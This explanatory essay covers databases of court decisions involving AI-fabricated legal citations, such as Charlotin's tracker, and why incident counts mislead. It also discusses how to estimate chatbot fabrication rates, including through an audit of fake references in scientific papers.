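The best-known decision of this kind is *Mata v. Avianca*, from a lawsuit against an airline. Two lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, the penalty was also for bad faith, because he found that the two had avoided the truth and made misleading statements to the court.

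*Mata* made the problem famous, but eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) points out that Charlotin's list includes a ruling from eight days earlier.

The programmer Simon Willison wrote about *Mata* at the time and expected the publicity to deter other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. By then Charlotin had listed 116 cases from 12 countries.

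### What Charlotin records

Charlotin started the database in April 2025, when he was teaching about the limits of language models in law and found little data on fabrication. To qualify, a decision must discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and the court, not just an opposing party, must have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions where someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, which he describes as a judgment call. He does not try to track fake citations that no court discussed.

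For each decision he gives the court, the date, the kind of person who used AI, the tool, the outcome and any monetary penalty. He also sorts the faults into types:

- "Fabricated" covers fake citations, along with invented statutes and exhibits.
- "False quotes" are words that the cited source does not contain.
- "Misrepresented" means that the source is real but does not support the claim.
- "Outdated advice" covers repealed laws and overturned cases.

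The database has no field for the prompt. A column for further details occasionally includes one, usually in the lawyer's own account.

Most people in the database had no lawyer. When Vaquill AI downloaded the data on 12 October 2026, 885 of the 1,492 US entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Courts often issued only a warning, and Charlotin had marked a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyer entries.

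Charlotin's database contains some errors. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn checked 117 US entries about lawyers and paralegals in October 2025 and removed one duplicate and two that involved people without lawyers. One dispute can also have two legitimate entries. *Russell v. Mells*, a Florida appeal, appears once for an order to explain the fake citations and again for the referral to the state bar.

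The total grew about twentyfold in a year and a half.

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 |
| Early June 2025 | 149 |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The December figure comes from Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) gives 719 for mid-December, so neither figure is exact to the day.

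Part of the early growth came from Charlotin adding older decisions, and publicity probably contributed, because he relies partly on referrals. But 2026 has more decisions than all earlier years combined.

### Whether the number is falling

In *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert (2026) reports Charlotin's counts for each quarter of 2026. The daily averages in the table are calculated from these counts.

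| Quarter of 2026 | Cases | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First | 462 | 5.1 |
| Second | 435 | 4.8 |
| Third | 376 | 4.1 |
| Fourth, up to 23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better models and tools. He also thinks the problem is smaller than its publicity suggests, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Whether 2,334 is a lot depends on how many filings people prepared with AI, which the database doesn't record.

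The fall may be partly due to delay, because decisions can take weeks or months to reach the database. The four quarterly counts add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But the database held only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added roughly 230 of the older ones later, increasing the total for the years up to 2025 by about a third.

The database was still gaining older decisions in autumn 2026. Its total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but it listed only 117 cases from the fourth quarter. At least 33 of the additions must therefore have been decided before October, assuming Charlotin removed none.

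The drop in the fourth quarter is the least reliable, because many of its decisions had probably not reached him yet. The third quarter would need another 59 cases, or 16% more, to match the second. That is possible, but late cases had already had almost eight weeks to come in, and the second quarter may gain cases too. Delays affect the small drop from the first quarter to the second the least.

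The counts show more clearly that the rapid growth stopped. Ochsner reports that Charlotin's cases had reached five or six a day by December 2025. The average for the first quarter of 2026 was about the same, and no later quarter has exceeded it so far.

Most other counts end too early to confirm a fall. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and reported in May that the number was still growing each year, despite predictions that newer models would fix the problem. In Canada, National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) counted 7 decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in the first three and a half months of 2026. These figures are compatible with a peak early in the year.

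### What could explain a fall

A drop in the use of AI is an unlikely explanation. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in Santa Clara County, California. The researchers found almost no signs of AI drafting in complaints from 2022, but found them in over a third of those they examined from 2026. The exact share is uncertain because one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their estimate against older filings to reduce this problem.

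If more people are using AI but fewer are getting caught citing fake cases, better models and web search are both plausible reasons.

More careful checking by lawyers would also lower the count, even if chatbots had not become more reliable. Garner, who writes on legal language for the ABA Journal, notes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations. Judges may also have become less inclined to write about a familiar problem.

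Even a real fall in the number of these decisions would be weak evidence about the newest models, because a court can rule long after the chatbot replied. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer $5,000 over a brief for which he had used ChatGPT the year before.

### Subtler errors

Another possibility is that chatbots now make mistakes that are harder to notice. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often involves false quotes or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

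Above the Law described errors like these in 2024. A lawyer named Guyer had used AI tools on a brief that quoted the Supreme Court's *Bostock* opinion as saying "make a mockery of the law", where the opinion uses the word "absurdity". Guyer explained that the software had taken "mockery" from a quotation in another case that *Bostock* cited. Both cases were real and helped the argument, so a reader who looked them up without checking the quotation would have found nothing wrong.

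Charlotin's database includes false quotes and misrepresented cases as well as fake cases. A switch from fake cases to these other errors could still lower his total, because courts probably notice them less often. *Is this Citation on Point?*, a 2026 conference paper, notes that database lookups catch most fake cases, while a real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to detect.

Misquotes and misrepresented cases are also harder for software to detect than invented citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports a test in which GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught every non-existent citation but only 82.6% of the misquotes and 84.0% of the misrepresented cases. The number of logged cases could therefore fall even if the number of errors did not.

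Most database entries still involved fabricated material in late 2025. Of 100 entries for decisions from November and December of that year, 80 list at least one fabricated item, 19 list only other faults, such as false quotes, and one lists no faults. If subtler errors are replacing fabrications, the share of entries with a fabricated item should be clearly lower in late 2026. Anyone can check this with Charlotin's data, which is free to download.

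### Decisions that don't establish the use of AI

Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a similar list for the United Kingdom. In February 2025 he knew of two or three British cases. By October 2026 his list had 100 entries (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases &amp; Fake Citations Tracker*). About a quarter come from employment tribunals, and 64% involve people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves.

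Lee includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones. He warns that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly, and that 100 entries are not necessarily 100 separate judgments. So his total is best read as a count of British incidents in which AI may have played a part.

In the Canadian count, courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 102 (74%) of the 138 decisions with fictitious cases. A strict list of AI errors would therefore leave out 36 decisions that a list of fake citations would include.

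Lawyers also made citation errors before chatbots existed. In *A Typology of Typos*, Sobel, Liu and Park (2026) examined millions of US legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found that about 6% of citations were defective each year. They argue that it is impossible to tell from the form of a bad citation whether an AI invented it or a person made a mistake.

That argument is strongest for small faults. A mistyped volume number can lead to the wrong page, and the Princeton researchers found more than ten such typos in appeal briefs written before language models. But a reader can usually still find the real case by name. When a brief cites several cases that don't exist under any name or number, AI is a much likelier explanation than typos. The Stanford researchers relied on this reasoning when they used Charlotin's cases as known examples of AI-written filings. The reasoning is sound for most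 of his entries but too strong for the few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

### State v. Smith

On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer accepted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked enough, but could not explain how they got into the brief. She told the court that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" the section that cited them.

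The court removed the two citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. It did not determine where the citations came from and did not need to, because lawyers must verify what they file whether or not they use AI.

Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed the case among 48 documented incidents in its LLM Production Incident Tracker. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), an article by the news service newswire.nz, points out that this broke the tracker's rules, which exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing where they came from. The entry reported the lawyer's denial accurately but named generative AI as the system involved.

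Axis uses a text-matching rule and a check by a language model, which must produce an exact quotation from the judgment. Editors can also enter cases by hand. Newswire.nz could not find out which of these led Axis to include the case. Requiring a quotation doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, because the model could meet the requirement by quoting a sentence in which a lawyer denies using AI.

The denial doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers the writing of the section, and a fake case can enter a brief during research. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (November 2026), by the blogger guestposter, quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who had cited an imaginary case. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Someone who copies a case from such a response may not think of it as using AI.

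AI is probably the source of the two Nebraska citations, but the available evidence does not prove it, so the accurate label is "origin unknown". Charlotin has a label for such doubts. He lists *Peggie v. Fife*, a Scottish employment case in which the judgment itself contained false quotes, as "Alleged AI Use" because the tribunal denied that AI was responsible.

In *Prososki v. Regan*, another Nebraska case from 2026, the opposing party asserted that AI had produced the many non-existent or inaccurate citations in a divorce appeal. The state Supreme Court struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline. An opponent's assertion is weaker evidence of AI use than an admission or a chat log, and a tracker that treats all three alike will overstate the evidence that AI was involved.

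### What people had asked the chatbot

Court records reveal little about prompts, and most don't name the tool. Pfefferkorn found a named tool in only 34 of 114 US cases involving lawyers. A year later, Vaquill AI found a named tool in 117 of 587 cases. In most of the others, Charlotin had entered "Implied" or "Unidentified" for the tool.

ChatGPT appeared most often in both counts, in 18 of the 34 cases and about 57 of the 117. It is also very widely used, so these counts don't show that it is less accurate than its competitors. Roughly 30 to 40 of the 117 entries named a product sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw's or LexisNexis's tools.

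A judge has little reason to ask for the exact prompt. The lawyer is responsible for the brief whatever the prompt was, so the court mainly needs to know whether the cited cases exist and whether anyone checked them. When a prompt becomes known, it is usually because a lawyer has to explain what went wrong.

In *United States v. Czartorski*, a federal case in Kentucky, the lawyer said he had researched relevant cases himself, then entered them in ChatGPT and asked it to identify arguments in them that helped his side. Charlotin's entry for the filing lists three fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones. By his account, the lawyer had not asked for new cases or tried to make the chatbot fail.

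It would help to know what he entered, because ChatGPT either added false material to full opinions he had pasted in or, if he typed only their names, had to fill in the contents from memory or a search. The same difference was decisive in Frederick Riehl's conversations with ChatGPT.

The New Mexico lawyer's request was also routine. He was appealing a client's murder conviction and said he had used ChatGPT to summarise the trial, Scarcella (2026) reports in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*. The brief he filed contained false testimony from witnesses who did not exist. A search of published decisions would not have caught these fabrications because they concerned the facts of the case, so someone had to compare the brief with the trial record.

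In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit against the maker of Claude, someone used Claude for an even simpler task, formatting the references in an expert's declaration for the company. MBHB's *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem* describes how the declaration ended up citing an article that did not seem to exist. The article was later found, so the citation had wrong details but was not invented.

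Other users may have barely written a prompt. Charlotin lists Google AI Overview as the tool in *Choksi v IPS*, a 2025 English High Court case. A lawyer who types a legal question into a search engine can receive a generated answer without asking a chatbot.

The people giving these accounts were defending themselves to a judge and had good reason to describe their requests as innocent. None of the accounts includes a full chat log. But a lawyer who wants to win has little reason to elicit a fake case deliberately, because the other side can expose it in a few minutes. Court decisions therefore show more convincingly than most screenshots that chatbots fabricate answers for people who want true ones.

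People who try to correct fake citations can also introduce more fabrications. In *Smith v. Santander Consumer USA*, a 2025 Indiana case, a plaintiff without a lawyer had cited a fake case and asked permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index". The court agreed, but the index contained more hallucinations.

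## What the number of recorded failures says about reliability

Collections of chatbot failures don't show how often chatbots fail, because they leave out the answers that were fine. Charlotin's 2,334 court decisions, for example, don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many briefs people prepared with a chatbot.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) list three things that a raw count of incidents mixes together: how much people use a system, how often it fails per use, and how likely someone is to report a failure. For fabricated answers, this gives:

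entries = answers given × share fabricated × share of fabrications reported

### Two invented chatbots

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 100 million | 5 million |
| Share fabricated | 0.1% | 1% |
| Fabricated answers | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Entries, if users report 1 fabrication in 1,000 | 100 | 50 |

B is ten times less reliable, but A has twice as many entries because it gives twenty times as many answers.

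Dividing the entries by the number of answers gives the right ratio between A and B only if users report the same share of fabrications for both. Here they do, so A has 1 entry per million answers and B has 10. If B's users reported only 1 in 10,000 fabrications, B would have 5 entries, or 1 per million answers, and would look as reliable as A.

Real counts are just as hard to interpret. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more AI incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. But OpenAI makes one of the most widely used chatbots, and incident databases rely on news coverage, which favours large companies in English-speaking countries. OpenAI's high count could reflect heavy use, heavy news coverage or poor reliability.

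### Counts that rose while rates fell

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which figures for both failures and use are available, because US companies must report certain crashes. The federal regulator recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The 2025 mileage is partly an extrapolation, but it would have to be below about 108 million for the crash rate to have risen.

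They found a similar pattern in conversations where US users turned to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in an estimated 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with these failures fell from about 60% to 33%. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12.

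These estimates are rough because the team applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. The team calculated only a 59% chance that use had grown while the harm rate had fallen. If the estimates are right, the total number of people harmed also rose.

The database's entries also vary widely in how many cases they cover. Some of the 12 describe one person, while two others, which draw on broad statements or assessments, account for nearly all of an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases.

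### How failures drop out before anyone counts them

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a failure must pass to appear in a public incident database. Applied to fabricated answers, each stage loses different ones:

- Detection: someone has to notice the error. A fake reference that nobody looks up goes no further, so the most convincing fabrications are among the likeliest to disappear here.
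- Attribution: someone has to recognise it as an AI failure. A reader who can't find a source may blame a careless author. In *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska court never established where the two fictitious cases came from.
- Recording: someone has to make a record that survives. This stage loses errors in chats that users close or delete.
- Disclosure: the record has to reach someone who reports it. As Li, Bickersteth and colleagues point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), people may hide their use of AI at school or work if they weren't allowed to use it, and companies have little incentive to publish problems they find in testing.
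- Capture: the database has to pick up the report. It will probably miss a story that appears only in a small local newspaper or in a language its contributors don't read.
- Scope: the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident, which for the AI Incident Database excludes most errors that harmed nobody.

Public records of chatbot failures miss fabrications that nobody detects, and their scope excludes most of those that the user catches at once. The recorded errors are therefore mostly ones that one person relied on and another person then caught. Fake cases in legal briefs fit this description well, which helps explain why they are so prominent in the records.

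The losses compound from stage to stage. If, hypothetically, 30% of fabrications passed each stage, only about 1 in 1,400 would pass all six. Differences between kinds of error compound too. An error twice as likely as another to pass each of three stages will be over-represented by a factor of eight relative to the other.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, failures are most likely to be recorded when they are sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, and have English-speaking victims who speak up. Gemma's invented accusation against Senator Blackburn had all these features, whereas a made-up reference in a student's homework has almost none.

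### Who fills the AI Incident Database

The database's contents also depend on what journalists write and who submits it. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports. They explain that the press favours surprising or controversial events, only a very small fraction of the stories reach the database, and nearly all of those are in English. In their view, such data usually reflect reporting habits more than how often the events occur.

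Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions and found that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 (84%) of them. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, though some use alerts or searches.

The interests of a few people can therefore shape the totals. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire by sound. They caution that this may be a sampling effect, because a small team of the database's editors submitted many of the reports. One frequent contributor said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time. So the number of reports about an incident is a poor measure of how serious it was or even how much coverage it got.

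*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines incidents involving children, describes a similar bias in three public databases. The databases favour sudden events that lead to legal action or public alarm, and harms that build up slowly rarely produce anything to report. A pupil who picks up small historical errors from a chatbot over a school year would be easy to miss for the same reason.

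Li and colleagues linked 198 of 499 incidents involving generative AI to malicious use and 56 to hallucination, but they warn that their data probably don't represent how often each harm occurs. Many of the malicious incidents were deepfakes, which make good news stories, whereas tests that check every reply find fabrications in many routine answers.

Changes in the number of recorded failures over time are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects. Public interest in AI leads to more reports, but each failure attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine. According to the paper, under-reporting is probably the stronger effect, so the count could fall simply because journalists have lost interest.

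Reports also arrive late. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an average delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents in the database. The most recent months therefore look better than they were, and this is probably true of the latest quarter in Charlotin's database.

The same study suggests that the database misses many incidents. The database contained 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, while the federal regulator recorded 537 crashes in 2024 alone. The two sources define their events differently, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. No comparable official list exists for chatbots' false answers, because the AI reporting laws that Mengesha and colleagues reviewed in May 2026 cover only serious or catastrophic incidents.

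### From one entry to a measurement

A chatbot with no recorded failures may be reliable, or it may have few users who report failures. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about burglary. If 99% of a city's residents say they have had no burglary, burglaries are at least rare, but the same answer from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence that they are rare.

Estimating a failure rate requires counting the clean results as well. Anyone with an archive entry can run its exact prompt n times on a named version of a model, in new conversations with the same settings. If k of the replies contain the fabrication, the estimated rate for that prompt is k/n. The count should exclude the original failure, because it is the reason for choosing the prompt.

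If the failure never recurs in n runs, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate, p, may be higher. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean replies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three.

| Clean runs in a row | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

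*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. The exact formula is better for smaller samples. For Riehl and Walters's two clean runs, it gives an upper bound of 1 − √0.05, or about 78%, which rules out very little.

Drug regulators face a similar problem, because doctors and patients report side effects but nobody reports the patients who had none. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using such reports to state how common a side effect is. If the effect never appeared in the trials, the guidance recommends using 3/n, where n is the number of patients studied. This can make a rare effect look more common than it is, since 3/n is an upper limit and not an estimate. Likewise, if a prompt produces 30 clean replies, 3/30, or 10%, is an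 upper limit on its failure rate and not an estimate of it.

The runs also have to be independent, or nearly so. At temperature zero, a model tends to give almost the same reply every time, so 300 runs may contain little more information than one. A test of what users will see should use the product's normal settings, including web search if it is on by default.

Even a perfect result applies only to the prompt and model version tested. Running an old entry's prompt on a current model can't establish how often the old model failed.

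### Famous examples and their near variants

A company may patch a famous failure, as OpenAI did in ChatGPT's early weeks, without fixing the underlying weakness. A later model may also have learned the right answer from articles about the mistake. In either case, the model may answer the original prompt correctly hundreds of times and still get similar questions wrong.

A fair test therefore needs near variants, which keep the question's structure but change its details. A variant of Thera Crane's question about New Year's Day could ask whether it is unlucky that Valentine's Day will fall on Friday the 13th, which is also impossible. Variants of the badger saying that Google explained would be newly invented sayings.

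Suppose the original prompt produces no failures in 100 runs, but 12 of 100 variants fail when run once each. The model has learned to handle the famous example but not similar questions reliably. If none of the 100 variants fail, the upper bound on the failure rate for questions of that kind is about 3%, provided the variants are a fair sample of them. Running one prompt 100 times can't establish that bound for other questions.

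The result still doesn't give the chatbot's overall fabrication rate. The tester chose this kind of question because it had already caused trouble, and most users ask about other things.

### An audit of 111 million references

Checking every item in a defined set, whether or not anyone suspects an error, avoids selecting for failures. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested year limits, did this in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* for 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical research.

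A program first searched a combined index of two large databases for each title and found 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed references to non-scholarly works, such as news articles, and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. The team searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% that were still unmatched.

Google Scholar also lists works found only in other papers' references, so a fake citation can get its own entry. For that last step, the team therefore generally accepted a work listed this way as real only if at least three papers had cited it.

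Some references in papers from before ChatGPT also remained unmatched, because of obscure publications, formatting problems and software errors. The share of unmatched references was fairly steady until late 2022, so the team used November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, as its baseline and counted only the increase above it as fake citations. It also adjusted for changes in which journals and other venues the papers cited.

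As an invented example, suppose that 0.3% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 0.7% have none now. The estimated share of fake citations is the difference, 0.4%. Then about 57% (0.4/0.7) of the unmatched references are probably fake, but the method can't identify which ones.

To check this reasoning, eight students searched the web by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. According to *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the share of references that did not exist broadly agreed with the estimates.

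The table gives the results for August 2025.

| Collection | Estimated fake citations, as a share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |

PubMed Central has more than ten times as many fake citations as SSRN, though its rate is only a seventh as high. This is the pattern of the two invented chatbots in real data. (The PubMed Central number appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample to the whole collection.)

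Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 fake citations in the whole of 2025. Their data ended in August, so they extended the growth curve over the remaining months. The figure is therefore partly a forecast, not a tally of individually identified references, and the method can't justify six digits of precision.

The true number may well be higher. The audit looked only for non-existent titles, so it would have missed a real title with invented authors, and it excluded the 18.2% of references that gave no title. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), a study of peer-reviewed conference papers, also counts references whose author lists are substantially wrong.

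### What the audit can't attribute

The audit can't prove that AI was responsible for any particular fake reference, or show which chatbot produced it, what the author typed or whether web search was on. The evidence that AI was responsible is statistical. Fields with more signs of AI-written text had more fake citations (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with more of these signs. But any other change after November 2022 that made references harder to find would also raise the estimate.

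Most of the affected papers contained only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The surgery paper with 18 fabricated references out of 30 is therefore far from typical, but much more likely to attract attention. The audit found the problem spread thinly across many papers, so an archive of notorious papers would give the false impression that a few reckless authors cause it.

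The rates are also far below those in experiments. Linardon and colleagues found that 19.9% of GPT-4o's citations were fake, about 50 times arXiv's 0.39%. This doesn't mean that chatbots are 50 times more reliable in real use. Authors find many references without a chatbot, and they remove some of the fakes before anyone else sees the paper. Roughly:

published rate = share of references from chatbots × chatbots' fabrication rate × share of fakes that authors miss

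Suppose chatbots supply 5% of references, 20% of those are fake, and authors miss 40% of the fakes. The share of published references that are fake is then 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.40, or 0.4%. It is also 0.4% if chatbots supply 20% of references and 5% of those are fake. The chatbots' fabrication rate differs fourfold between these hypothetical cases, so the published rate alone can't show how reliable the chatbots are.

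For the same reason, the steep rise since mid-2024 doesn't show that models got worse. Researchers may have used them more or checked their output less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants, which write citations automatically, may have contributed.

Moderators and journals also remove some fake citations, but not many. An estimated 78.8% of the fakes in arXiv submissions passed the site's moderation. In 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in PubMed Central, 85.3% of the fakes remained in the published version.

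Zhao and colleagues think the fabrication rates in experiments are probably an upper bound on those in real documents, because nobody in an experiment removes the errors. That is reasonable for published papers, but the full rate for a given request applies when a student copies a chatbot's references without looking them up.

### What a collection of failures is good for

A single verified entry proves that a failure is possible. If a company advertises that its product never invents a case, one complete record of an invented case refutes the claim, whatever the user typed and however many attempts it took. Mengesha and colleagues also use incident databases to set a minimum for the amount of harm, reasoning that the true amount can't be lower than what people have already documented.

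Collections can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. Checking only case names would miss the invented testimony in the New Mexico murder appeal, and asking only one question would miss the excerpt that Bing made up to support its earlier invention.

Entries that include the full prompt can be reused as test questions. Dutta and colleagues did this with the *Good Will Hunting* conversation, which on its own showed only that GPT could invent a film scene. They repeated it for other films and counted the correct denials too, so they could calculate how often each model invented a scene.
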